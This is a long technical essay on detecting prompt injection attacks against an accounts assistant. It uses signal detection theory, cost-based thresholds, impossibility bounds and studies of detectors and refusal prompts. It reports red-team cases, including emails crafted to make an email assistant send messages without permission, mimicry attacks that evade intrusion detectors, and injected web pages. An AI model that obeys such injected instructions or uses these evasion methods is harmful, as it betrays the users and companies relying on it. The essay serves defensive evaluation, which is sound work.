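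A buyer should therefore ask for the hit rate at a false alarm rate the company could tolerate, and how the tester chose the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports hit rates at a 1% false alarm rate but acknowledges that each threshold was set on the same benign messages used for the evaluation. This favours the detectors, because a company has to set its threshold before the messages arrive.

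A fixed threshold can also produce more false alarms on longer texts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that divides a document into windows and flags the document if any window scores above the threshold. False alarms accumulate over the windows as they do over the messages in a session. If each window independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 98% of clean 2,000-word documents, which have 402 windows each. A threshold chosen on short emails may therefore be useless for contracts.

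### The threshold with the lowest cost

The best criterion depends on how common attacks are and on what each kind of error costs. Let *q* be the probability that a message with a particular score is an attack, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*, and letting the message pass has an expected cost of *q* × *M*. The alarm is cheaper if *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, or in terms of odds:

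*q* / (1 − *q*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds of an attack after seeing the score. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among attacks than among benign messages. Moving the earlier odds to the right side gives the rule:

raise an alarm if likelihood ratio > (benign cases / attacks) × (*F* / *M*)

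Both costs are relative to the outcome of the correct decision. If a phone call would have stopped an attack, for example, *M* is the loss from the attack minus the cost of the call.

The two parts of the rule often conflict. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, bombs are so rare that a screener should want strong evidence before flagging a bag, but missing one would be so terrible that weak evidence should be enough. Landy adds that people set their criteria poorly when the odds are far from even, which is a reason to calculate the threshold instead of relying on a reviewer's instinct.

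For the accounts assistant, suppose a simple rule has already picked out the 10,010 requests for data or money, and the detector scores only those. There are 1,000 legitimate requests for every attack. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio is 1,000 × 1/100, or 10. This means the assistant should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack is above 1 in 101. This threshold is the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 10. Ulvila and Gaffney found their best settings on ROC curves in a similar way.

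With equal-variance normal scores, the criterion that meets this requirement is c = ln(required ratio) / d′. For a detector with a d′ of 3, c is 0.77, the hit rate is about 77% and the false alarm rate is about 1.2%. At a d′ of 1, c is 2.30, and the rates drop to about 3.6% and 0.25%. The table also includes a detector with a d′ of 2, and results for when a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. The last column counts the harm of one false alarm as 1.

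| Cost of a miss | d′ | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No detector | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.6% | 0.25% | 9.6 | 25 | 990 |
| 100 | 2 | 44% | 1.6% | 5.6 | 157 | 717 |
| 100 | 3 | 77% | 1.2% | 2.3 | 117 | 349 |
| 1,000 | No detector | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 69% | 31% | 3.1 | 3,085 | 6,171 |
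| 1,000 | 2 | 84% | 16% | 1.6 | 1,587 | 3,173 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 93% | 6.7% | 0.7 | 668 | 1,336 |

When a miss costs 100, the best setting for the weakest detector lets through more than 96% of attacks, because most of its scores are poor evidence. An attack with an average score has a likelihood ratio of about 90 if d′ is 3, but only about 1.6 if d′ is 1, far short of the 10 required. Alarms on such scores would nearly all be false, and checking them would cost more than letting the attacks through. Setting this detector to catch 77% of attacks would raise about 3,900 false alarms and make the total cost more than four times that of having no detector.

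When a miss costs 1,000, the required ratio falls to 1 and the criterion moves to the midpoint for all three detectors, although their scores are unchanged. The weak detector now catches 69% of attacks and is worth having if the company can check the 3,085 genuine requests it flags each month.

If a missed attack costs even more, the weak detector becomes nearly worthless again, this time because it should flag most requests. With the earlier figures of $50,000 for a successful attack and $10 for a phone call, a miss costs about 5,000 times as much as a false alarm. The required ratio is then 0.2, and the detector with a d′ of 1 should flag 87% of genuine requests. That costs only about 5% less than checking every request without a detector. A weak detector helps most when checking every request and checking none would cost about the same.

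### When scores don't follow a normal curve

The likelihood-ratio rule holds for distributions of any shape, but the rates in the table are correct only if both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spreads. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a version of the theory that allows the signal scores to vary more than the noise scores. Plotting z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate) at several thresholds gives a line whose slope is the benign standard deviation divided by the attack standard deviation, so a slope of 1 indicates equal spreads.

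The relative spread of attack and benign scores matters when someone tests a detector at one threshold and uses it at another. Suppose a test finds a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and the company wants a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The test doesn't show how the spreads compare, so it can't determine the hit rate at the new threshold. The hit rate will be about 30% if the spreads are equal, about 65% if attack scores are twice as spread out as benign ones, and about 1% if benign scores are twice as spread out as attack scores.

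Heavy tails can also make the required likelihood ratio unreachable. Landy mentions the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal curve, as a possible explanation for some human errors in setting a criterion. If both sets of scores followed it with a d′ of 1, no score would have a likelihood ratio above about 4.1. If the required ratio were 10, the best policy would be never to raise an alarm.

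Look-alike requests also include many kinds of message, and one kind, such as genuine emails about new suppliers, might cluster at the top of the range. A large sample of real look-alikes is therefore a safer basis for estimating the false alarm rate than a fitted curve. At a false alarm rate of 0.25%, even a sample of 10,000 would leave only about 25 messages above the criterion. The hit rate is harder to measure, because a company with 10 attacks a month has few examples, and attackers can reword later attacks.

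### Experiments that separate sensitivity from criterion

Many detectors are language models instructed to judge whether a message is an attack. Developers who are unhappy with such a detector often rewrite its instructions. Whether this changes d′ or only c has to be tested by experiment, and three studies from late 2026 measured d′ and c separately in related tasks.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under 72 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). The prompts came in eight families, with priorities such as refusing harmful requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions that also covered uncertain cases. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and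 refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

All 13 models had a lower criterion (c), meaning that they refused more readily, under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The average c was 0.30 under the refusal prompts and 0.55 under the answering prompts. This difference in emphasis had a much smaller effect on d′, and the direction of the effect varied between models. More explicit prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding guidance for uncertain cases lowered it to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. In a model with those average values, changing from the vaguest to the most detailed prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4.6% to 5.8%.

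The choice of model mattered far more. Among the ten models that answered all 850 requests, average d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. The other three, all commercial frontier models, answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual scores are much less certain. The calculations assume equal variances. Another language model classified the responses and agreed with a human rater on 69% of a sample of 105.

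A detector's system prompt can also state how common attacks are. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how such statements affect a different task, judging whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. The study used six open-weight models, each before and after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Some prompts gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as 20%, and others gave it as 80%.

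Raising the stated share moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever share the prompt stated. Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a clean test, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

The size of the shift varied widely. An ideal observer who learned that the AI share was 80% rather than 20% would multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. The original models multiplied them by 1.2 to 4. After assistant training, five of the six multiplied them by far too much, from about 39 to more than 50,000. Naming the human share first, instead of the AI share, made the effect about 150 times smaller in one model.

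Some of Laubrock's models also had a negative d′, meaning they gave human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. Moving the criterion can't correct a reversed ranking. Simple classifiers trained on the same models' internal activations separated the texts well, so the models held useful information that their answers didn't reflect. Adding 16 correctly labelled examples to the prompt raised d′ reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages, but adding two hardly helped.

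Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how models decide whether to act. They asked 44 open models 1,880 questions about whether a tool would improve a physical situation. For instance, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. The researchers used a fixed rule to calculate how much each tool would help. They then measured how steeply a model's share of "yes" answers rose with that figure (its sensitivity) and the value at which the share crossed 50% (its criterion).

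Larger models in the same family were generally more sensitive, but size did not determine the criterion. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one was biased against acting and the other toward it. Accuracy can hide such differences. On a separate test of when to call a tool, two models had almost equal balanced accuracy, 65% and 64%, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

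Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion. They changed a model's internal activations by adding a pattern linked to "yes" answers, and trained a copy of the model to imitate the result. In four models, this made the copies more likely to act. Sensitivity showed no statistically significant change, though for two of the models the margins of error were too wide to rule out a modest one. Accuracy rose by one to five percentage points because all four models had acted too rarely. On other benchmarks where a model already acted too often, the same shift generally didn't improve accuracy and sometimes made it much worse.

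Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity in all four models and improved accuracy on unseen questions by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not carry over consistently to other benchmarks. A company that trains a detector on someone else's examples may therefore see little benefit on its own requests.

### Telling a detector to be more careful

None of these studies tested a prompt injection detector, so their results apply only by analogy. Still, they suggest that an instruction such as "be more careful" will mostly lower the criterion.

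A prompt change that mainly lowers the detection threshold can look like an improvement. Suppose the accounts assistant's detector flags 60% of attacks and 10% of look-alikes, and after a developer adds a stern warning to its prompt, it flags 80% and 24%. d′ is about 1.5 with either prompt. The company catches two more attacks a month and raises 1,400 more false alarms. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, catching those two attacks is worth only 200 false alarms, so the new prompt does more harm than good. At a ratio of 1,000, catching them is worth 2,000 false alarms and the new prompt is worth having, but the company could have had almost the same result by lowering the threshold with the old prompt.

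A numerical threshold is also easier to control than a warning. Dong and colleagues found that adding a constant, chosen using 50 labelled examples, to the score of one answer word worked about as well as altering the model's activations. The two kinds of case were far more evenly balanced in those tests than in an accounts inbox. To set a very low false alarm rate there, a company would need thousands of legitimate messages that look like attacks. Stating the base rate in the prompt is a poor substitute for a threshold, because Laubrock's models reacted so differently to the same figure.

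To judge a new prompt, a developer can run the old and new versions on the same labelled messages, including plenty of legitimate ones that resemble attacks, and compare their hit rates at the same false alarm rate. If the new version does no better, it has only moved the threshold. A prompt that includes the company's current list of auditors is more likely to pass this test than one that urges caution.

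## Finding the errors that no detector can remove

An attack and a legitimate message can give a detector the same input, so even the best detector will make some errors at any threshold. Statistical decision theory gives a lower limit on these errors, which helps a company decide whether it needs a better detector or more information.

### The best possible detector

The likelihood ratio, which gave the threshold that minimizes expected loss for a detector's scores, also identifies the best detector. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, a detector that flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most attacks possible for its false alarm rate.

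Suppose the company will accept a fixed number of false alarms. Flagging every message of a certain kind catches some attacks and raises some false alarms. The likelihood ratio measures how many attacks the company catches for each false alarm, so it does best by flagging the kinds with the highest ratios first and stopping when it reaches the limit. Swapping one of those kinds for another with a lower ratio would catch fewer attacks for the same number of false alarms. If flagging all of the last kind would exceed the limit, the detector flags a random part of it.

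The lemma applies to everything the detector receives, such as the full text of an email. Most detectors condense this into a single score, which can discard evidence. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text, that a crude score may reduce the separation between two groups but cannot create any. The ideal detector's ROC curve therefore lies on or above the curve of every other detector with the same input. A company can't build the ideal detector because nobody knows the exact probabilities of real emails, but it can work out what would limit such a detector.

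### Overlap between attacks and legitimate requests

Suppose that requests to the accounts assistant come in three kinds, and that the detector learns only the kind. The percentages below are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of legitimate requests | Share of attacks | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| New payee, established sender | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| New payee, new sender | 1% | 40% | 1% |

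Flagging a kind of request adds its share of all legitimate requests to the detector's false alarm rate, while passing it adds its share of all attacks to the miss rate. Either way, the sum of the two rates rises by at least the smaller share. Flagging a random part of the kind doesn't help, because that adds a weighted average of the two shares, which is never below the smaller one.

The smaller shares total 20%, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate must add up to at least 20%. A detector that flags both kinds of request with a new payee reaches this minimum, with 10% misses and 10% false alarms.

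This 20% is the overlap between the two distributions. The total variation distance is the rest, here 80%, or 0.8. Textbooks usually define it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, which gives the same answer: half of 80% + 41% + 39% is 80%. The definitions agree because the smaller of two numbers *a* and *b* equals ½(*a* + *b* − |*a* − *b*|), and each column adds up to 1. The general rule is therefore:

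miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) prove this in *CAPTURE* for any kind of observation and for rules that randomise. A detector reaches the minimum by flagging every observation that is more probable under an attack than under a legitimate workflow (a likelihood ratio above 1).

When scores follow normal curves with equal spreads, d′ determines the distance. A d′ of 1 gives 0.38, a d′ of 2 gives 0.68 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.87. With its threshold at the midpoint, the detector with a d′ of 3 had a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 6.7% each. These add up to 13%, and no other threshold on the same scores gives a lower sum.

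Perfect detection requires a distance of 1, meaning that no honest sender could produce a message that an attacker might send. Few company inboxes are likely to meet that condition.

Additional information can increase the distance. Hossain and colleagues show that it never makes the best possible rule worse, since the rule can ignore it. It improves the rule only if it would sometimes change the decision. A list of current auditors could do that for the email about Lena Hart, but the email's font probably could not. This guarantee assumes the best possible rule and an attacker whose methods stay the same, so a real detector can still become less accurate when it has more to read.

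### Why the fewest errors can be the wrong goal

The sum of the two error rates gives them equal weight, although the accounts assistant receives 1,000 legitimate requests for every attack. The Bayes error is the smallest share of all cases that any rule gets wrong, and it takes the base rate into account. For each kind of request, it counts the smaller of these two quantities and then adds up the results:

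base rate × share of attacks, or (1 − base rate) × share of legitimate requests

If attacks and legitimate requests are equally common, the Bayes error is half of 1 minus the total variation distance, which is 10% in the example. With other base rates, the distance alone does not determine the error.

Now apply the three kinds to the assistant's 10,000 legitimate requests and 10 attacks:

| Kind of request | Legitimate | Attacks |
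|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 9,000 | 1 |
| New payee, established sender | 900 | 5 |
| New payee, new sender | 100 | 4 |

Legitimate requests outnumber attacks in every row, so the rule with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. It makes 10 errors in 10,010 cases, or 0.1%, but misses every attack, even though the kind of request is good evidence of whether it is an attack. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging the last row is better than never raising an alarm, because it prevents four misses, which are as bad as 400 false alarms, and causes only 100. Flagging the middle row would do more harm than good, because it would prevent misses as bad as 500 false alarms but cause 900.

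The raw count of errors is even more misleading if the attacks are perfect imitations and the total variation distance is 0. Letting everything through still makes only 10 errors, and a vendor could truthfully call that rule 99.9% accurate. Let *p* now stand for the share of requests that a rule allows. Because the two groups are indistinguishable, the rule allows the same share of each on average, so it lets through 10*p* attacks and blocks 10,000(1 − *p*) legitimate requests.

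| Share allowed | Attacks let through | Legitimate requests blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 5,005 |
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 100% in every row, and stopping one more attack always means blocking another 1,000 legitimate requests. The company should therefore block everything if a miss does more than 1,000 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate request, and allow everything if it does less. No policy in between does less total harm than both of these extremes. Holding the "most suspicious" tenth of requests works no better than holding a random tenth if the suspicion is unrelated to whether a request is genuine.

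### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a similar result for a single decision. They divide everything the agent observes, including its memory, past conversations and tool replies, into verified and unverified information. Verified information comes from checks the agent can rely on, such as confirmation that an email was sent from the finance director's mailbox. Everything else is unverified, including the email's statement that Lena Hart is the company's auditor.

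The proof then compares two possible states of the world. In one, the email about Hart is genuine, and sending the invoices is appropriate. In the other, a thief wrote it, so sending them is inappropriate. The two states form an indistinguishable pair if they meet these conditions:

- The attacker could produce the unverified information using only the inputs they control.
- The verified information does not rule out the attack.
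- The agent's complete observation is the same in both states.

An agent's policy sets the probability that it acts on a given observation. The observation is the same in both states, so this probability, *p*, is too. The agent wrongly sends the invoices to the thief with probability *p*, and wrongly refuses to send them to the real auditor with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that never acts at random always makes the wrong choice in one of the two states.

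The proof does not depend on how the agent reaches its decision, so a more intelligent model faces the same limit. The result is the total variation bound applied to one pair of situations whose distance is 0.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian emphasise in their appendix that the theorem is conditional. An indistinguishable pair need not exist in every deployment. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm determines what is appropriate. If the agent could use a trusted check to verify whether Hart was the auditor, its observations would differ between the two cases and the theorem would no longer apply to that pair. A corollary extends the trade-off to every set of checks available to the agent, but it assumes that each set leaves at least one indistinguishable pair.

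The paper's abstract goes further, claiming that unless the defender blocks genuine requests, an adversary "can always construct a context" in which a blocked action appears legitimate. The informal argument for this is that an attacker can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each verification mechanism covers only some of them. This is persuasive for an agent that may do almost anything for a good enough reason, but weaker for an agent with a narrow job. If the accounts assistant can pay only into accounts that the company has confirmed, inventing a new context won't get it to pay into any other account. The limit then depends more on the range of actions the agent can take than on the range of contexts the attacker can invent.

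The theorem also does not specify how common the pairs are, which makes a large practical difference. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 legitimate requests name a recipient the company has not confirmed, and all 10 attacks imitate those 300 perfectly. The total variation distance over all requests is 0.97. A detector that flags every unconfirmed recipient misses no attacks and has a false alarm rate of only 3%. Among the 310 requests it flags, however, no detector with the same information can distinguish attacks from legitimate requests better than chance. The insoluble problem is therefore limited to 310 requests instead of 10,010, and one in 31 of them is an attack.

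### Recovering provenance inside a model

Some impossibility results concern the model itself. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) consider whether a model's internal representations reliably show which text came from the developer and which came from outside.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Most models use the same conversion for every source, so the word "write" starts with the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in an attacker's email. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for identifying the source from the representation is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. This minimum is zero only if the two sets of representations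 never overlap.

The overlap is easy to prove for single tokens, because instructions and outside text share many words. In three models' vocabularies, between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages. But a detector doesn't have to judge tokens one at a time. As text passes through a model's layers, each token's representation comes to include information about its position and the words before it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that these later representations also overlap.

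One argument for the assumption is that complete separation would leave a model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions. This argument is weak because a model could use one component of each representation to record where the text came from and share the rest between instructions and user input. That component would completely separate instructions from user input without stopping the model from reading either.

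Their measurements don't show how often a good classifier would confuse the two kinds of text. They compared 300 texts of each kind at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The two groups differed most at layer 8 and less at layer 31, the last one tested. But the statistic they used, maximum mean discrepancy, can't be converted into an error rate.

Even if some overlap is certain, the resulting error may be tiny. With an overlap of one in a million, the smallest possible error would be one in 2 million, which a company with 10 attacks a month would probably never notice. The theorem also holds for an overlap of one half. Attackers can look for inputs that increase the overlap, and Pant and colleagues expect the error to approach random guessing as attackers gain resources, but say they have not proved this.

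Their main theorem combines the provenance result with the fact that developers can train a model on only a finite number of ways to encode a message, while an attacker can always choose another. Correct behaviour on the training examples therefore can't guarantee that the model's decisions about refusals, tools and memory will never depend on the encoding. The theorem doesn't prove that a particular model will fail. In a small test by the same researchers, two models refused the harmful requests in all five injections they received.

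The theorem exempts several designs:

- models that process trusted and untrusted text with separate encoders
- models whose structure prevents untrusted text from influencing the parts that make control decisions
- systems in which separate software, outside the model, authorises tools and actions
- models that attach a source tag to each token that no user can change

Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the last group. It gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer. Ordinary markers around a user's message don't qualify, because an attacker can type the same markers. If the accounts assistant only proposes payments and conventional software decides which to release, the theorem does not apply to that decision.

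Another impossibility theorem covers defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such defence can make every output safe if it changes prompts continuously and preserves the model's usefulness. The theorem does not rule out safer training, different architectures or defences that give up some usefulness.

Even perfect source tags would not solve the accounts assistant's main problem, because they would label both the real and the fake emails about Lena Hart as outside text.

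### The attacker's side of the overlap

Attackers can choose messages that increase the overlap between attacks and legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues account for this in their bound by replacing the total variation distance with the smallest distance that any feasible attacker could achieve. The defender may do worse than the bound suggests, because the ideal rule compares how probable a message is under an attack and under legitimate use, and a defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy can't calculate the first probability.

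They built a system that decides whether a new statement about a user's preferences should change an assistant's memory. Attacks with a fixed strategy succeeded 11.5% of the time, but the rate rose to 24.7% when the attacker had the system's weights and could adapt. One group of attacks relied on the user copying a passage from an attacker's document into the conversation, which labelled it as the user's own text. A filter based only on provenance let 43.6% of these through, compared with 17.5% for the full system.

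Research on imitating legitimate behaviour goes back much further. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied pH, a detector that monitored programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file. During training, pH recorded short patterns of calls from each program, and it later treated unfamiliar patterns as signs of an attack.

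Wagner and Soto described evasion with two sets. One contains every sequence of calls that the detector accepts, and the other contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists if and only if some sequence is in both sets. They wrote a program to search for such a sequence, starting from an existing attack on a file server.

Padding the attack with harmless calls was easy. An attacker could make nearly any call harmless by giving it an invalid argument so that it failed, and pH didn't check whether calls succeeded. Even so, the first search found no undetected version, because the original attack needed three calls that never appeared in the server's normal patterns. The researchers therefore changed the attack to add a secret administrator account to the password file instead of opening an interactive command line. The search then found a sequence that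 hid eight useful calls among more than a hundred others and would raise no alarm.

Imitation made this attack somewhat less convenient for the attacker and, once the search program existed, took a few hours of searching. Wagner and Soto did not measure how much skill a real attacker would need. They checked the sequence against the learned patterns but never ran the finished attack on a protected machine. They also tested only one attack on one server program.

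The evasion also exploited pH's failure to record the arguments of calls. pH recorded that a program had opened a file but not which file, so opening a standard library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it. Wagner and Soto recommended monitoring arguments as well as the order of calls. In *Anomalous System Call Detection*, Mutz, Valeur and colleagues built a detector that monitored arguments, for example by learning the usual length and characters of file names. They acknowledged that it would miss an attack whose arguments were indistinguishable from normal ones.

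Adding evidence doesn't necessarily make imitation difficult. Later detectors also recorded which part of a program made each call. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* presents a technique for evading them. It notes that the extra information clearly complicates an attack, but that it is less clear how much it constrains the attacker.

The wording of an email is especially easy to imitate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an attacking model up to 15 attempts in each of three runs to make an email assistant send a message without the user's permission. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. Unrefined emails had worked less than 1% of the time. The target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best emails also fooled three other models in 63% to 93% of cases. These figures measure how easily the agents were deceived, and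 the attacker had the advantage of knowing the assistant's standing instructions.

The attacker can't copy everything, however. A thief can reproduce a supplier's invoice exactly, but a payment into the supplier's real account earns the thief nothing. If an act harms the company and a legitimate act doesn't, the two must differ somewhere, often in the payee or the recipient. The defender can use that difference only if they can observe it and know which value is correct. For example, a detector that reads the account number on an invoice can't use it to identify the fraud if it has no record of who owns the account.

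The same applies to a person who approves an agent's actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a case where a user approves one use of an email tool. An injected instruction can use up that approval before the agent sends the reply the user wanted. Approving the exact call, including its recipient, is secure under the paper's formal definition. In practice, the approver also has to notice if the recipient is wrong.

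Sometimes an act doesn't show whether the person doing it is honest. In the refund example, honest and dishonest employees both ask for the money to go into their own accounts, so monitoring the payee would not help. The company would need a record of the approval that the employee couldn't forge.

### Poor detectors, missing information and disagreement

A detector's mistake has three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response. The detector may have missed evidence in its input, the input may have lacked the necessary information, or people may disagree about the correct answer.

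*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives a likely example of detectors overlooking evidence. It tested detectors on the same web pages in different formats, always including the full text of the injection. Hit rates were 14 to 16 percentage points lower when the pages were in Markdown, a plain format that uses simple symbols for headings and links. A better detector could probably have caught many of the missed attacks from the text alone, unless the lost formatting was the only sign that something was wrong.

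The same tests showed that an agent can follow an injection that it is able to detect. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model also flagged the page as an attack in a separate detection test, so missing information can't explain those failures.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on politely worded instructions hidden inside ordinary documents. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. One detector gave the same kind of instruction 0.523 when it stood alone. Surrounding it with meaningless filler raised the score, while a coherent document of the same length lowered it. This sensitivity to harmless text suggests that the detector is poor, but some of the low scores may also reflect missing information, because the document alone doesn't show what the user had delegated.

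A second detector can help separate these explanations. Hossain and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-pass rate. If a detector's balanced accuracy is *A*, the total variation distance must be at least 2*A* − 1. Suppose one detector catches 85% of attacks with 5% false alarms, giving a balanced accuracy of 90%. The distance is then at least 0.8, so error rates totaling 20% are achievable from that input. If the company's own detector has error rates totaling 45% on the same messages, at least 25 percentage points of that are due to that detector.

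If every detector fails, the test can't show whether the evidence is absent or all the detectors are poor. The sample must also be large enough, because a lucky result on a small one would exaggerate the distance. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of accuracy.

A legitimate message and an attack that match in everything the detector receives are stronger evidence that it lacks information. Reviewers can then add one fact, such as the date the company hired Lena Hart, and see whether the right answer becomes clear. Some facts may never appear in the message. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) notes that the text of a command can't reveal whether its source has been authenticated. Training the detector on more emails won't supply that fact, but connecting it to the mail system's records might.

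People can disagree even when they have all the facts. Suppose Lena Hart is the auditor and the finance director did write the email, but the address is her personal one. One manager may consider this normal and another a breach of policy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that reasonable people disagree about such norms, and their theorem takes the norm as given. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that the line between benign and injected instructions is often ambiguous.

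A detector's published accuracy can hide these disputes. For *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), one model labelled the data and another checked the labels. They agreed on 95% of the examples. The developers excluded the rest, most of which lay on the boundary of a category called "suspicious". The detector recognised 99% of malicious instructions in the test but only one of the six suspicious cases. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but excluding disputed examples probably makes a detector's measured accuracy higher than it would be in an office.

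Schnell argues that error rates have no clear meaning until someone defines the class the detector is supposed to find. This matters especially when attacks are rare. If two managers disagreed about 1% of the accounts assistant's 10,010 requests, they would dispute about 100 cases, ten times the number of attacks. A detector that matched one manager's judgement perfectly would make about 100 errors by the other's. Neither a better model nor more evidence would remove those errors, so the managers would need to agree on a written rule before testing the detector.

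## Testing detectors on attacks that resemble legitimate work

Once the managers have agreed on a written rule, the company can test how well a detector follows it. Published scores are a poor substitute because most test sets compare obvious attacks with obviously benign text. A test for the accounts assistant needs attacks that closely match legitimate requests, a false alarm rate fixed in advance, and enough benign messages from the company's own inbox to measure that rate.

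### Pairs that differ in one fact

To build a matched pair, a tester takes a genuine request and changes one fact, so that acting on the request would break the company's rule. For example, a genuine invoice might give the bank account that the company has on file for the supplier, while the attack version changes only the account number. The detector should receive everything it would have in daily use, including the supplier's record, and should give the attack version the higher score. A detector that assigns scores at random will do this in about half the pairs.

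The changed fact must affect the detector's input. If the detector receives identical inputs for both cases in a pair, as with the real and fake emails about Lena Hart, the pair shows what information the workflow lacks but shouldn't count against the detector.

Testers can also change a message's wording while keeping the facts the same. A clerk might legitimately write, "Ignore my previous email and pay the attached invoice instead." If the detector's score drops sharply when testers reword this as "Please pay this invoice, not the one I sent earlier", the detector is responding to the phrasing.

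Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails show how hard it is to design such a test. The researchers labeled an email as an attack if it had a clause claiming authority for the assistant to act, and as benign if the clause was neutral. They ran two classifiers from Meta on all 8,400 emails. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

The test's fairness to the classifiers is debatable because they saw only the email, not the user's request. The right action depends on that request and not on either clause, so the test measures only whether the classifiers notice claims of authority.

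The low scores show that a company can't rely on either product to catch a false claim of authority. They don't prove that the emails can't be told apart. A classifier trained to notice claims of authority could probably do well, since the clauses are visibly different, but it would flag true approvals along with false ones.

AUROC is not very sensitive for paired data because it also compares emails from different pairs, so the difference between a contract and a meeting request can hide the effect of a single clause. Counting which email scored higher within each pair would be more sensitive. Even so, with 4,200 emails in each group, Prompt Guard's AUROC of 0.43 is too far below 0.5 to be chance, which means it tended to give the neutral emails higher scores.

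A fairer test would include the user's request and label each case by whether the user had authorised the reply. It would suit detectors such as AlignSentinel, which also receive the user's task.

*BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, each consisting of a page with an injection and a clean copy. Most of the injections come from pages that a deployed browser agent read over the previous year. Because of the pairing, a detector can't succeed just by learning which kinds of site attract attacks. However, the clean copy has no legitimate instruction where the injection was, so a detector could do well by flagging any text that addresses an AI. Such a detector would raise false alarms on legitimate requests that resemble attacks.

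The researchers also chose these pages in a way that favours attacks models can recognise. A page from the browser agent qualified only if a classifier or a list of suspicious patterns flagged it and three language models, each asked twice, then gave at least four of six votes for an injection. The researchers later tested one of these models, GPT-5.5, as a detector. The researchers labelled 96% of the injections as explicit. Only 133 pages contained a fabricated authorisation thread, the attack most like a false approval in an accounts inbox.

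### Benign cases from the real workflow

A threshold that gives few false alarms on one kind of text may give many on another. *Confidently Wrong*, published in June 2026, set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts, then applied that threshold to 778 benign emails and tables. ProtectAI v2, a widely used open detector, flagged 40% of the emails and tables. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 15%, and the smaller one flagged 3%.

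Much stronger models also mistake benign web pages for attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 19% to 28% of benign pages, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%, but it caught fewer attacks. On HTML pages, the published figures imply that Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of attacks and GPT-5.5 caught about 98%.

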